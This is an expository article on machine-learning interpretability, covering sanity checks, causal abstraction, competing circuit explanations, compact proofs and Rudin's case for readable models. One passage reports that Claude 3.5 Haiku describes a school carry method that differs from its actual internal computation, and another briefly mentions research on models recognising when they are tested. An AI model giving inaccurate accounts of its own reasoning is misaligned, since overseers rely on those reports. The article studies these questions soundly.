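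Sutter and colleagues found that such maps can often be learned in practice. On the task with two pairs, a linear map, which only rotates or reflects the activity, matched the comparison algorithm well in the early layers but much less well in the third. A flexible map, which is itself a neural network with ten layers, matched it nearly perfectly in every layer. Flexible maps scored over 80% even on a network with random weights. But they scored only around 50% for an algorithm that copies the first item and then computes the answer in one step, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the maps being too small.

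They also tested Pythia, a family of language models built for research, on sentences like one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The correct continuation is "Juana". The algorithm has a single intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. With a flexible map, models with random weights matched this algorithm 100% of the time, although they could not do the task. The proof assumes a network that solves the task, so the experiment suggests that the problem extends beyond the networks the proof covers.

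Restricting φ to linear maps makes the test informative again. In the largest Pythia model tested, linear maps scored close to 100% only once training was complete, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. An eight-layer map scored nearly 100% from the start of training to the end.

Restricting the map to linear functions assumes that networks store concepts as directions in their activity. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some concepts are not stored this way, and a linear test could miss these. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so they may have been doing part of the task themselves. Another safeguard is to test the map on material it wasn't trained on. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible map's score was low, which suggests that it had learned facts about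 particular names rather than how the model identifies the recipient.

### Random networks as controls

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if a method explains it as convincingly as it explains a trained network, the explanation cannot be evidence of what training produced. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues turned this into a standard test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They randomised a network's weights, either layer by layer or all at once, and compared the saliency maps before and after. For a simple model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradients are w₁ and w₂, so changing the weights changes the explanation, but the explanation from a more elaborate method may not change. Adebayo and colleagues also compared maps from a network trained on the correct labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels.

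According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), tests showed that the maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, did not depend on the weights or the training data, although people had found them convincing. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses the same test on a newer kind of image classifier and notes that a map can look coherent because it traces the edges in a picture, even if those edges did not affect the decision.

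A method that fails the test may still be useful. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task and the images. It used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, so a correct map had to highlight that object. Guided Backpropagation passed on these pictures. When a picture contains only one object, maps from trained and random networks may look alike because there is nothing else to highlight.

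Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. Sparse autoencoders usually have too many features for people to name, so a language model often describes each one. Researchers then give another copy of the model the description and some text with words marked, and ask whether the marked words activate the feature. If it usually answers correctly, the feature gets a high interpretability score.

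Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In many cases, features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models, especially for the larger models. As a control, they gave a trained model random noise in place of each word, and the scores fell almost to chance. So the scores do measure something, but what they measure can come from the text itself rather than from training. A random network still responds to the same word in a similar way each time, so it can have a feature that is active only for the word "Tuesday", which is easy to describe.

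They found that a different measurement could tell the networks apart. If pₜ is the share of a feature's activity that falls on token t, the entropy

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

is zero when the feature responds to only one token and higher when it responds to many. In trained models the entropy increased in later layers, as one would expect if features there stood for more abstract ideas. In random models it was generally lower and did not increase in this way. The experiment therefore does not show that sparse autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models. It shows that a high interpretability score is poor evidence that they have.

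### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the activity predicted the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested a very large number of places without correcting for matches that occur by chance. If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, 10,000 tests will produce about 500.

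*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability researchers often make comparable mistakes, and that they should treat explanations as statistical estimates. To test one, they would choose a measure T of how well it fits, such as a probe's accuracy, and repeat the whole analysis on B random versions of the network. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random versions with T at least as high) / (B + 1)

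With 20 random versions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The test therefore takes fairly little compute, and it doesn't require retraining the network.

The paper tries this on probes. Probes on every layer of BERT, a language model from Google, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing. But probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights did well enough that no layer of the real model was significantly better. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers were significantly better than the random copies. The other layers may still contain grammatical information, since much of it is available from the words alone and survives random processing. What training added is the difference between the real model's score and the random copies' score.

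Comparing trained layers with random ones can also support a claim about what a model has learned. Probes on a Pythia model could partly recover the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Their R² was about 0.45 before the model had done any processing and about 0.38 after random layers. Probes did significantly better on the trained model's final layers than on the random ones, so training had taught the model something about geography beyond what was in its representation of the names.

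Beating a random network is a low bar, as the paper acknowledges. It shows that training made a difference, but the explanation may still describe that difference wrongly. The paper therefore proposes that researchers state which questions an explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure errors. The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = E[D(q(N), e(q))]

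where q is a question about the network N, such as what it would output if we changed a certain value, q(N) is the true answer, e(q) is the answer the explanation gives, and D measures how far apart they are. E is the average over the questions. If the questions are swaps and D is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, interchange intervention accuracy is 1 − L(e). As with an opinion poll, researchers can ask only a sample of the possible questions, so they should report a margin of error. They should also say which alternatives they have ruled out, since incompatible explanations can have equally low errors.

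The paper argues that many of the improvements in methods so far, such as limiting the complexity of probes or adding random baselines, are statistical remedies that people have introduced one method at a time. This is its reply to the objection that researchers need better methods rather than more statistics. It is a good reason to apply such remedies to every method, although they cannot replace ideas about what to look for. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses.

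### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Researchers can test a language model's explanation of itself in the same way, by comparing it with what they find inside the model. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

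Lindsey and colleagues found a different method inside the model. One group of features estimated the size of the answer, combining "something near 36" and "something near 60" into "near 92". At the same time, another group computed the last digit: a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activated a feature for sums ending in 5. The model combined the two results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. The same features were active when they analysed the answer in the conversation where the model was also asked about its method.

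The model may have learned to add and to explain addition by separate processes. Training adjusted its weights until it gave correct sums, and it learned to explain them by imitating explanations in its training data, mostly people's descriptions of their own methods.

The account of the internal method comes from the readable substitute, which is imperfect, but interventions on the original model support part of that account. The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in some contexts that don't look like arithmetic, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the model gave the year as 1998.

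## Choosing between explanations that fit equally well

Passing tests like these does not rule out other explanations. In 2023, two groups of researchers analyzed the same kind of small network, trained on the same task, and described different mechanisms. Each group supported its account with experiments on the network's internal activity.

### Matrices or cards

The network receives two shuffles of five cards and has to output the single shuffle that gives the same result as doing the first and then the second. There are 120 possible shuffles, and combining any two always gives another of the 120. Together they form what mathematicians call a group. The order of the two shuffles matters. Reversing the cards A, B, C and then swapping the first two gives B, C, A, while swapping the first two and then reversing gives C, A, B. Each shuffle appears in the input as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing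 in the input indicates that shuffles move cards.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network multiplies matrices, which are square grids of numbers. It is possible to assign a matrix ρ(a) to every shuffle a so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab), where ab is the combined shuffle. On their account the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and gives each candidate answer c the score

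tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹))

Here c⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes c, and tr adds up the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when c⁻¹ undoes ab, so the highest-scoring c is the right answer. Two sets of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's output scores. One set consisted of 4 × 4 matrices. The other consisted of single numbers, +1 for a shuffle that takes an even number of swaps and −1 for one that takes an odd number. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the 4 × 4 version of ρ(ab) from the internal activity, the network did worse than random guessing.

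Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same set-up and found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from the trivial case of +1 and −1. They concluded that the network works with sets of shuffles called cosets, such as all the shuffles that move the first card to fifth place. Suppose a unit tests whether the combined shuffle does this. The first shuffle moves the first card to place k, and adds 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to the unit for k = 1 to 5. The second shuffle moves the card in place k′ to fifth place, and adds −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 for k′ = 1 to 5. The total is zero exactly when k = k′, meaning that the first card ends up fifth. With 25 such tests, one for each pair of starting and finishing places, the network can identify the combined shuffle.

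A unit outputs max(0, total), which is zero for any negative total, so the network needs another unit with the signs reversed. This led to the prediction that replacing max(0, total) with the total's absolute value would improve the network without any retraining. The matrix account gives no reason to expect this improvement, but when Stander and colleagues made the change, the loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

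They also argued that most of the evidence for the matrix explanation fits the coset explanation equally well. The output scores are one example, because for the 4 × 4 matrices, tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)) is the number of cards that ab and c put in the same place, minus one. A network that multiplied matrices and one that counted matching cards would therefore rank all 120 answers identically.

### An account that combines the two

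Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both groups had missed. It is easiest to picture with four cards, one at each corner of a tetrahedron. Every shuffle of the cards corresponds to a way of turning or reflecting the tetrahedron so that its corners change places as the cards do. The matrices describe these movements, and the corners keep track of the cards. With five cards, the corners are five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space. Wu and colleagues found that groups of units together compute

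f(z) = −Σ b·ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′ × max(0, a·(b − b′))

where x and y are the two shuffles, z is a candidate answer, a is a fixed arrow, and the sum runs over all pairs of corners b and b′. If z is correct, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ leaves every card where it is. The pairs that would then lower the score most are those with b = b′, and the last factor multiplies them by zero. If z is wrong, some corner b′ lands on a different corner b, and the score drops.

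On this account, both earlier groups had described individual units correctly but not how the units work together. Chughtai and colleagues had not said how the units carry out the multiplication. Stander and colleagues' description fit many possible weights, since countless sets of numbers cancel in the right places. The new account also explained a puzzling result from Chughtai and colleagues, that networks learn one set of 4 × 4 matrices much more often than another of the same size. The more common set needs only 5 corners and so 5² = 25 units, while the other needs 10 corners and 100 units.

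Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not work as the coset account describes, and the results followed the same pattern. Passing those interventions was therefore only weak evidence for the account, though failing them might have refuted it. Wu and colleagues instead tried to use each explanation to prove that a network is accurate. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 trained networks and nothing for about half, while the coset account guaranteed nothing for any of them. Many of the networks without a guarantee departed from the new explanation in specific ways, such as using a different arrow a for different pairs of corners. The dispute ended with a better explanation of about half the networks, although all of them had the properties that the two earlier groups reported.

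### How many explanations a tiny network allows

The two circuits for OR described earlier belonged to different networks. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that a single network can also have many explanations. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute this as "either input, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

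Méloux and colleagues tested every possible circuit in the network by keeping some parts and removing the rest, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to read each unit in a circuit as a logical operation, such as AND, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 explanations in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network that matched each one when they swapped internal values between inputs. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

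When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. Training a network to compute several logical operations at once reduced the number, but only up to four operations. A larger network trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

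The largest of these numbers are partly due to a weak test. A circuit passed if it gave the right outputs with the rest of the network removed, and incomplete circuits can pass such a test when a network has backup components. Méloux and colleagues also count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations, a distinction that matters more for editing the network than for understanding how it computes XOR. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they passed a test with interventions and include two different algorithms.

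Williams and colleagues welcome several explanations of the same network when they serve different purposes, but the explanations considered here all answer the same question at the same level of detail. Méloux and colleagues suggest that people might not need a unique explanation if every candidate is equally good for predicting and controlling the network. They point out that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Those formulations agree about every possible measurement, whereas two accounts of a network may disagree about what would happen if someone changed a particular internal value. When existing tests don't distinguish between the accounts, researchers can often devise another that might.

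### What makes one explanation better than another

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, take the dispute over shuffles as evidence that interpretability researchers need shared criteria for choosing between explanations. They draw these criteria from the philosophy of science and call them explanatory virtues. Accuracy is the probability P(x | E) that an explanation E gives to existing observations x. Fruitfulness is the probability it gives to observations people did not have when they came up with the explanation.

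An explanation can also show that several observations belong together. The measure for this is

log [P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E))]

Ayonrinde and Jaburi score an explanation by comparing the probability it gives to two results occurring together with the product of their separate probabilities. The score is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio, and they call its average over the observations that might be made unification. Suppose researchers damage part of a language model and test it on two tasks. Under one explanation, both tasks rely on the same component, so there is a 1/2 chance that both fail and a 1/2 chance that neither does. Multiplying the separate probabilities of failure gives 1/4, so the ratio for both failing is 2 and the explanation scores one bit. An explanation that treated the tasks as unrelated would score zero.

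Simplicity is hard to define. Three possible measures are the number of things an explanation refers to, the number of bits needed to write it down, and the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. These can rank explanations differently. For example, researchers usually train sparse autoencoders to use few features at a time, which limits the number of things each explanation refers to. Training them to minimise the number of bits instead makes them less likely to split one feature needlessly into several.

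The last of the main virtues comes from David Deutsch, who argues that good explanations are hard to vary. The ancient Greeks explained winter by saying that the goddess Demeter grieves each year while her daughter is in the underworld. We could replace Demeter with any other god and predict exactly the same winters. The modern explanation, that the earth's axis is tilted, has no such spare parts, and it correctly implies that Australia has summer while Greece has winter. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that an explanation is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of

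log P(x | E) − k(E)

where k is its complexity. Small changes should make it less accurate or more complicated. For this to exclude the Greek myth, every small change has to make the explanation strictly worse, because replacing Demeter makes it neither better nor worse.

A complete record of a network's arithmetic shows why accuracy is not enough. It is perfectly accurate, it describes real causes and anyone can check it. But it is as complicated as the network, covers each input separately and leads to no new predictions.

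### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate compact proofs highest among the methods they compare, because these proofs measure accuracy and simplicity together. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) developed the method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using 151 small transformers. Each transformer takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest, so there are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs.

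Gross and colleagues first worked out how the networks do it. A transformer's attention determines how much each part of the input contributes to the output. In these networks, each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the integer just below it, so 9 gets about 12 times (3.4²) as much as 7. The network then copies the number that gets the most attention.

We could prove how accurate a network is by running it on all 17 million inputs, which gives the exact answer and requires no understanding of the network. A shorter proof uses the fact that the output is a weighted mixture of what the network copies. If the network is right on certain simple inputs that each contain at most three different numbers, it must also be right on inputs that mix them, so we only need to check roughly 64³ cases. An even shorter proof uses the finding that attention depends almost entirely on a number's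 size. We can then group together all the numbers well below the largest and check only the worst case for each group.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Check inputs with up to three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Also group the small numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |

The unexplained dimensions are the quantities someone would still have to measure to describe the network fully if the explanation is right. The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first and loses less than five percentage points of accuracy.

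A proof can skip a case only if the explanation gives a reason why that case must come out right. The proof also assumes the worst about everything the explanation omits. A vague explanation therefore leads to a long proof, and a false explanation leads to a weak guarantee. Gross and colleagues found that, even among proofs of similar length, those that treated attention as depending only on size gave better guarantees for the networks where this was closer to the truth.

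Wu and colleagues used the same approach for shuffles. They built an idealised network that follows their explanation exactly. Because of its symmetry, if it is right for one pair of shuffles, it is right for all 14,400. They then calculated how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If, for example, the correct answer leads by 5 points in the idealised network and the differences could reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must also be right. This took an average of 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.2 seconds for checking every pair.

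A weak guarantee does not prove that an explanation is false. The person who wrote the proof may have missed a better way to use the explanation, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this could be true of their proof for cosets. Small errors can also weaken a guarantee. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of three matrices that together determine attention, the resulting error was small, but the proof had to allow for the worst way the three errors could combine, which made the guarantee useless. Nobody has yet found a way to get useful guarantees for much larger networks. A short proof may also rest on a pattern that a computer found and no person can grasp, so a proof's length measures only one part of understanding.

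### Whether the virtues point to the truth

Ayonrinde and Jaburi claim that an explanation with these virtues is more likely to be true, and they refer readers to the philosopher Samuel Schindler for the detailed argument. If they are wrong, the virtues might only make explanations more convenient.

Fruitfulness has the strongest case as a criterion, because a false explanation would need luck to predict something nobody expected. Yet the coset account correctly predicted the effect of using absolute values and was still incomplete. It was also easy to vary, since many different sets of weights would have fitted it equally well, and Wu and colleagues found the gap there. In this case, demanding an explanation that was hard to vary led towards the truth.

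Simplicity is more doubtful. If k is measured in bits and the logarithm is to base 2, the formula for hard-to-vary explanations can be rewritten as

log₂ [P(x | E) × 2^(−k(E))]

By Bayes' rule, this ranks explanations by how probable they are only if each extra bit of complexity halves an explanation's prior probability. Training need not produce networks that satisfy this assumption. For example, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds using two parallel calculations, so the shorter explanation, "add the units, carry the 1, add the tens", is false.

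There is a better argument for preferring explanations with fewer adjustable parts, which may not be the shortest ones. An explanation with many adjustable parts can fit the evidence whether or not it is true, as the model of frog cells with 13 free parameters did. If an explanation with fewer fits equally well, the fit is less likely to be an accident. But simplicity can't settle every case. Méloux and colleagues found that it did not single out one explanation of their networks, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

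Unification can be misleading. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite Zachary Wojtowicz and Simon DeDeo, who found that conspiracy theories are unusually good at connecting scattered facts. They make these connections by adding hidden causes and excuses for contrary evidence, which makes the theories complicated. So unification counts in an explanation's favour only when the connections don't each require a new assumption.

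### How much an explanation may leave out

Every explanation shorter than the network leaves something out. The philosopher Will Fleisher, in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), defends explanations that also misdescribe the network. Critics object that a surrogate such as LIME's weighted sum works nothing like the original model, so it can only rationalise the model's outputs. Fleisher replies that scientists learn a lot from idealised models that are also false in many respects. We should judge a surrogate in the same way, by whether it helps people understand the aspects of the model that interest them.

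The networks that find the largest of four numbers provide an example of this kind of idealisation. The order of the numbers slightly affects attention, but when Gross and colleagues removed that effect, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. The claim that order doesn't matter is therefore false but harmless, like ignoring air resistance when explaining how a brick falls.

Researchers who look for circuits often demand completeness instead. If C is the proposed circuit, M is the whole network and F measures performance, then

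|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small for every set of parts K within the circuit. In words, removing the same parts from the circuit and from the network should have the same effect. In the dead salmon paper's network, for example, a circuit containing only unit A is incomplete, because removing A leaves the circuit with nothing while the network still works through its backup, B. Adding B makes the circuit complete, and neither unit is superfluous, since each matters once the other has gone.

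The smaller circuit is a reasonable idealisation for someone who wants to know how the input reaches the output in normal use, but it would badly mislead an engineer who planned to remove A to disable the behaviour. Fleisher's defence therefore works only for a stated purpose, and even then someone has to check that the omitted parts make no difference to that purpose. Demanding completeness for every purpose would lead back to the full record of the network's arithmetic.

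### Full understanding or useful results

Interpretability researchers disagree about how far to pursue complete explanations. Neel Nanda, who co-authored the matrix account of shuffles and leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), published at the start of December, later announced that the team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team would instead work directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress by results on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for those problems. Nanda recommends that researchers start with the simplest methods, such as asking the model or reading its written reasoning, and design new ones only when these fail.

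Nanda's examples in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) include Anthropic's work on whether its Claude Sonnet model recognises that it is being tested. In that work, simple steering (adding a chosen direction to the model's internal activity) was more effective than complex methods.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the original goal of fully understanding how networks work. Gao argues that researchers are finding circuits that are simpler and more rigorously faithful. Some of this progress comes from training networks with most of their weights set to zero, which leaves fewer connections to explain. Gao also thinks understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is really going on in a model.

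Another critique, *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects to judging interpretability tools by a chosen downstream metric. The concern is reasonable, because steering can change a model's behaviour without anyone knowing why it works, just as a network can predict an orbit without revealing the law behind it. A method that succeeds on a proxy task may then fail on a new model, and nobody will be able to say what changed. But results on a task that the researchers did not design their explanation for also test its fruitfulness, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi count practical usefulness as one form of fruitfulness.

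The work on shuffles partly supports both sides. It took three research teams to explain about half of a set of networks with a single hidden layer, on a task that mathematicians understand completely, so a full account of a large language model looks very distant. On the other hand, the first two explanations had passed their authors' own tests. Wu and colleagues discovered how much was missing only because they tried and failed to prove that a network would work.

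## Readable models or explanations added afterwards

One way to understand a model is to start with a trained network and try to work out what it is doing, as in the research on shuffles. The alternative is to train a model that people can read from the start, such as a short list of rules or an equation. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks people should do this whenever a model's mistakes could seriously harm someone.

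### Why a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objects to post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method produces an account of an opaque model after training. She first considers a simpler model g offered as an explanation of an opaque model f. If g gives the same output as f for every input, nobody needs f, because people can read g and use it instead. If g ever gives a different output, it is wrong about f for that input. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and a person looking at a single case usually can't tell whether it is one of those.

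Close agreement would not make g faithful either, as the two circuits for OR illustrate, and g might not even rely on the same inputs as f. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores. The fitted model depended on race after allowing for age and criminal history, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of doing the same. But COMPAS does not seem to be linear, and age and criminal history are both correlated with race in the data. A linear model could therefore depend on race to make up for its poor fit, even if COMPAS does not use race. Rudin would call such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

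The dilemma applies only to explanations that stand in for the whole model. "You would have got the loan if you had owed $1,000 less" can be exactly true of a bank's model, since it describes only one case. Rudin objects that these narrower explanations leave out too much. For example, a saliency map can highlight the same parts of a photograph as evidence for a Siberian husky and as evidence for a flute. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, so judges have to allow for that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this. They could see the omission at once in a readable model, but a list of the most important inputs might not reveal it.

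### Three rules and COMPAS

Rudin's readable alternative to COMPAS is a list of rules, which a person applies in order until one fits:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

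An algorithm called CORELS found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida. It looks for the rule list f that minimises

(1/n) Σ 1(f is wrong about person i) + λ × (number of rules)

where n is the number of people in the data and λ is the price of a rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. There are far too many possible lists to try them all, but CORELS uses theorems to rule out large groups of them at once, and it found the best list in under a minute.

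The rule list and COMPAS have similar false positive and false negative rates on the Broward County data. COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information, so if people enter 1% of them wrongly, about 73% of forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain at least one mistake.

This is a good argument against COMPAS, but we can learn little from it about neural networks. COMPAS is opaque because it is secret. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin says its documentation suggests that people could follow the model if the company published it.

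Rudin has better evidence for the broader claim that readable models are often as accurate as complicated ones on structured data, where each column of a table means something, such as age or income. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build an opaque model of who would default on a loan and then explain it. Rudin's team entered a readable model instead, and Rudin reports that the readable models performed as well as the opaque ones. In an earlier project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the accuracy of the algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved accuracy much more than changing the algorithm did.

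These examples come from Rudin's own projects, and Rudin acknowledges that readable models take more computation and expertise to build. Still, the examples show that nobody should assume an opaque model is more accurate without trying a readable one. Rudin suggests requiring organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate readable ones are on the same task.

### Rashomon sets

Leo Breiman, the statistician who described the two cultures of modelling, noticed that very different models often fit the same data almost equally well. He named this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The Rashomon set contains all the models that are nearly as good as the best one:

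R(ε) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}

Here F is the collection of models under consideration, L(f) is the error of model f on the data, f* is the model with the lowest error, and ε is the extra error we are willing to accept. Rudin argues that when the set of models with error at most L(f*) + ε is large and varied, it probably contains at least one readable model.

Noise helps make the set large. Suppose a complicated model misclassifies 320 of 1,000 people and a three-rule model misclassifies 330. If the models disagree on 100 people, the complicated model is correct for 55 of them and the simple model for 45. A fair coin tossed 100 times gives a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time, so the data provide almost no reason to prefer the complicated model.

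In 2018 Rudin only suspected that large Rashomon sets were common. In an interview with Scallan (2026), *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, Rudin said the group now has several proofs that simple models will perform as well as complex ones under very general conditions when the data are noisy. Rudin gave loans, criminal risk and many healthcare problems as examples where the data are too noisy to support a complicated model. The argument seems weaker when there is little noise, as in measurements of planets or the labels of clear cat photographs. A readable model may still succeed in such cases, as Newton's law did for planets, but the argument from noise gives us no reason to expect it.

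Rudin also points out that people can search the Rashomon set for a model that meets another requirement, such as fairness, or use the set to check whether a variable matters in all, some or none of the good models.

That check matters to scientists because a readable model is only one member of the set. In *But Are You Sure?*, Marx, Park and colleagues (2023) generated data with three variables, of which only the first affected the outcome. The second was closely correlated with the first. They fitted a linear model to each of 100 samples of the data, and these models consistently understated the importance of the first variable. The weights were easy to read but would have misled anyone who relied on them. They therefore propose collecting the explanations of every model whose error is close enough to the lowest. If the true model is in F and ε is large enough for the amount of data, the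 resulting range will include the true model's explanation with a chosen probability, such as 95%. However, the range can be very wide.

### A defence of post-hoc explanation in science

Scientists can test what an explanation suggests, which a defendant in court usually can't. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) distinguishes the phenomenon, the model's account of it and the simplified explanation of the model. Critics such as Rudin compare the explanation with the model, but Oh thinks that in science it matters most how both relate to the phenomenon. In a medical example, feature attributions suggest a hypothesis about a biological mechanism, researchers test it, and the results help them choose what to investigate with the model next. Oh calls this mediated understanding. The explanation only needs to be true within limits that researchers state openly and check, a requirement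 Oh calls bounded factivity.

This is a convincing defence of using post-hoc explanations to find hypotheses. An experiment can confirm a good idea even if the explanation that suggested it misdescribed the model. But the experiment then provides nearly all the evidence, and researchers who follow an unfaithful explanation may test many bad ideas first. Oh excludes methods that perform no better than assigning scores at random, so researchers have to identify those methods.

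Oh also points out that we trust human experts even though their accounts of their own decisions are often reconstructions. This comparison is less helpful. We trust an experienced doctor's diagnosis because past diagnoses were right, and if we learned that the doctor's stated reasons were reconstructions, we would trust those reasons less. Similarly, a model's good record justifies relying on its predictions, but not on explanations of them.

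Rudin and Oh disagree less than you would expect from their titles. Rudin writes mainly about high-stakes decisions and finding faults in models, and accepts using opaque models to learn how much accuracy is possible.

### Images, language and sequences

Rudin's claim about accuracy depends on meaningful features, and a single pixel means almost nothing. A rule such as "if pixel 4,012 is dark, predict a sparrow" would be useless. For images, Rudin and colleagues instead build networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. To classify a bird, such a network might find that its head resembles the head of one clay-coloured sparrow and its throat resembles that of another. The network adds up the weighted similarities for each species and chooses the species with the highest total. These networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on.

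The comparisons are part of the calculation, so this explanation is not post-hoc. But the layers that compute how similar two patches are remain as opaque as before. A person can see that the network matched two throats, but not whether it matched them by colour, texture or lighting.

Language is also difficult because the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. A model that gives each word a readable weight and adds up the weights can't distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". Adding a weight for every ordered pair of words would help, but a vocabulary of 50,000 words has 2.5 billion such pairs, and many sentences depend on more than two words. Proteins pose a similar problem because amino acids far apart in the chain can end up next to each other when it folds. Nobody has built a readable model that matches large networks on tasks like these, so for now the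 choice is usually between an opaque model with imperfect explanations and a readable model that is much less accurate.

### Whether people use readable models better

A readable model may not help people make better decisions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), with four experiments on 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model had two inputs (number of bathrooms and floor area) for some participants and eight for others. Only half of each group could see the model's weights. All versions gave the same predictions for ordinary apartments, so any differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

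People who could see the workings of the two-input model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-input model with its workings hidden. On ordinary apartments, participants in every group would have done better on average by copying the model.

The researchers included apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms to see whether people would catch the model's mistakes. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first experiment, people who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't.

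| Experiment | Participants | Main change | Effect of visible weights on correcting the three-bathroom mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | None | Less correction |
| 2 | 750 | Prices ten times lower | Less correction |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning about unusual apartments | Less correction without the warning, no significant difference with it |

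The third experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model's prediction m. If u₁ is a person's first estimate and u₂ is the final one, the weight of advice is

|u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

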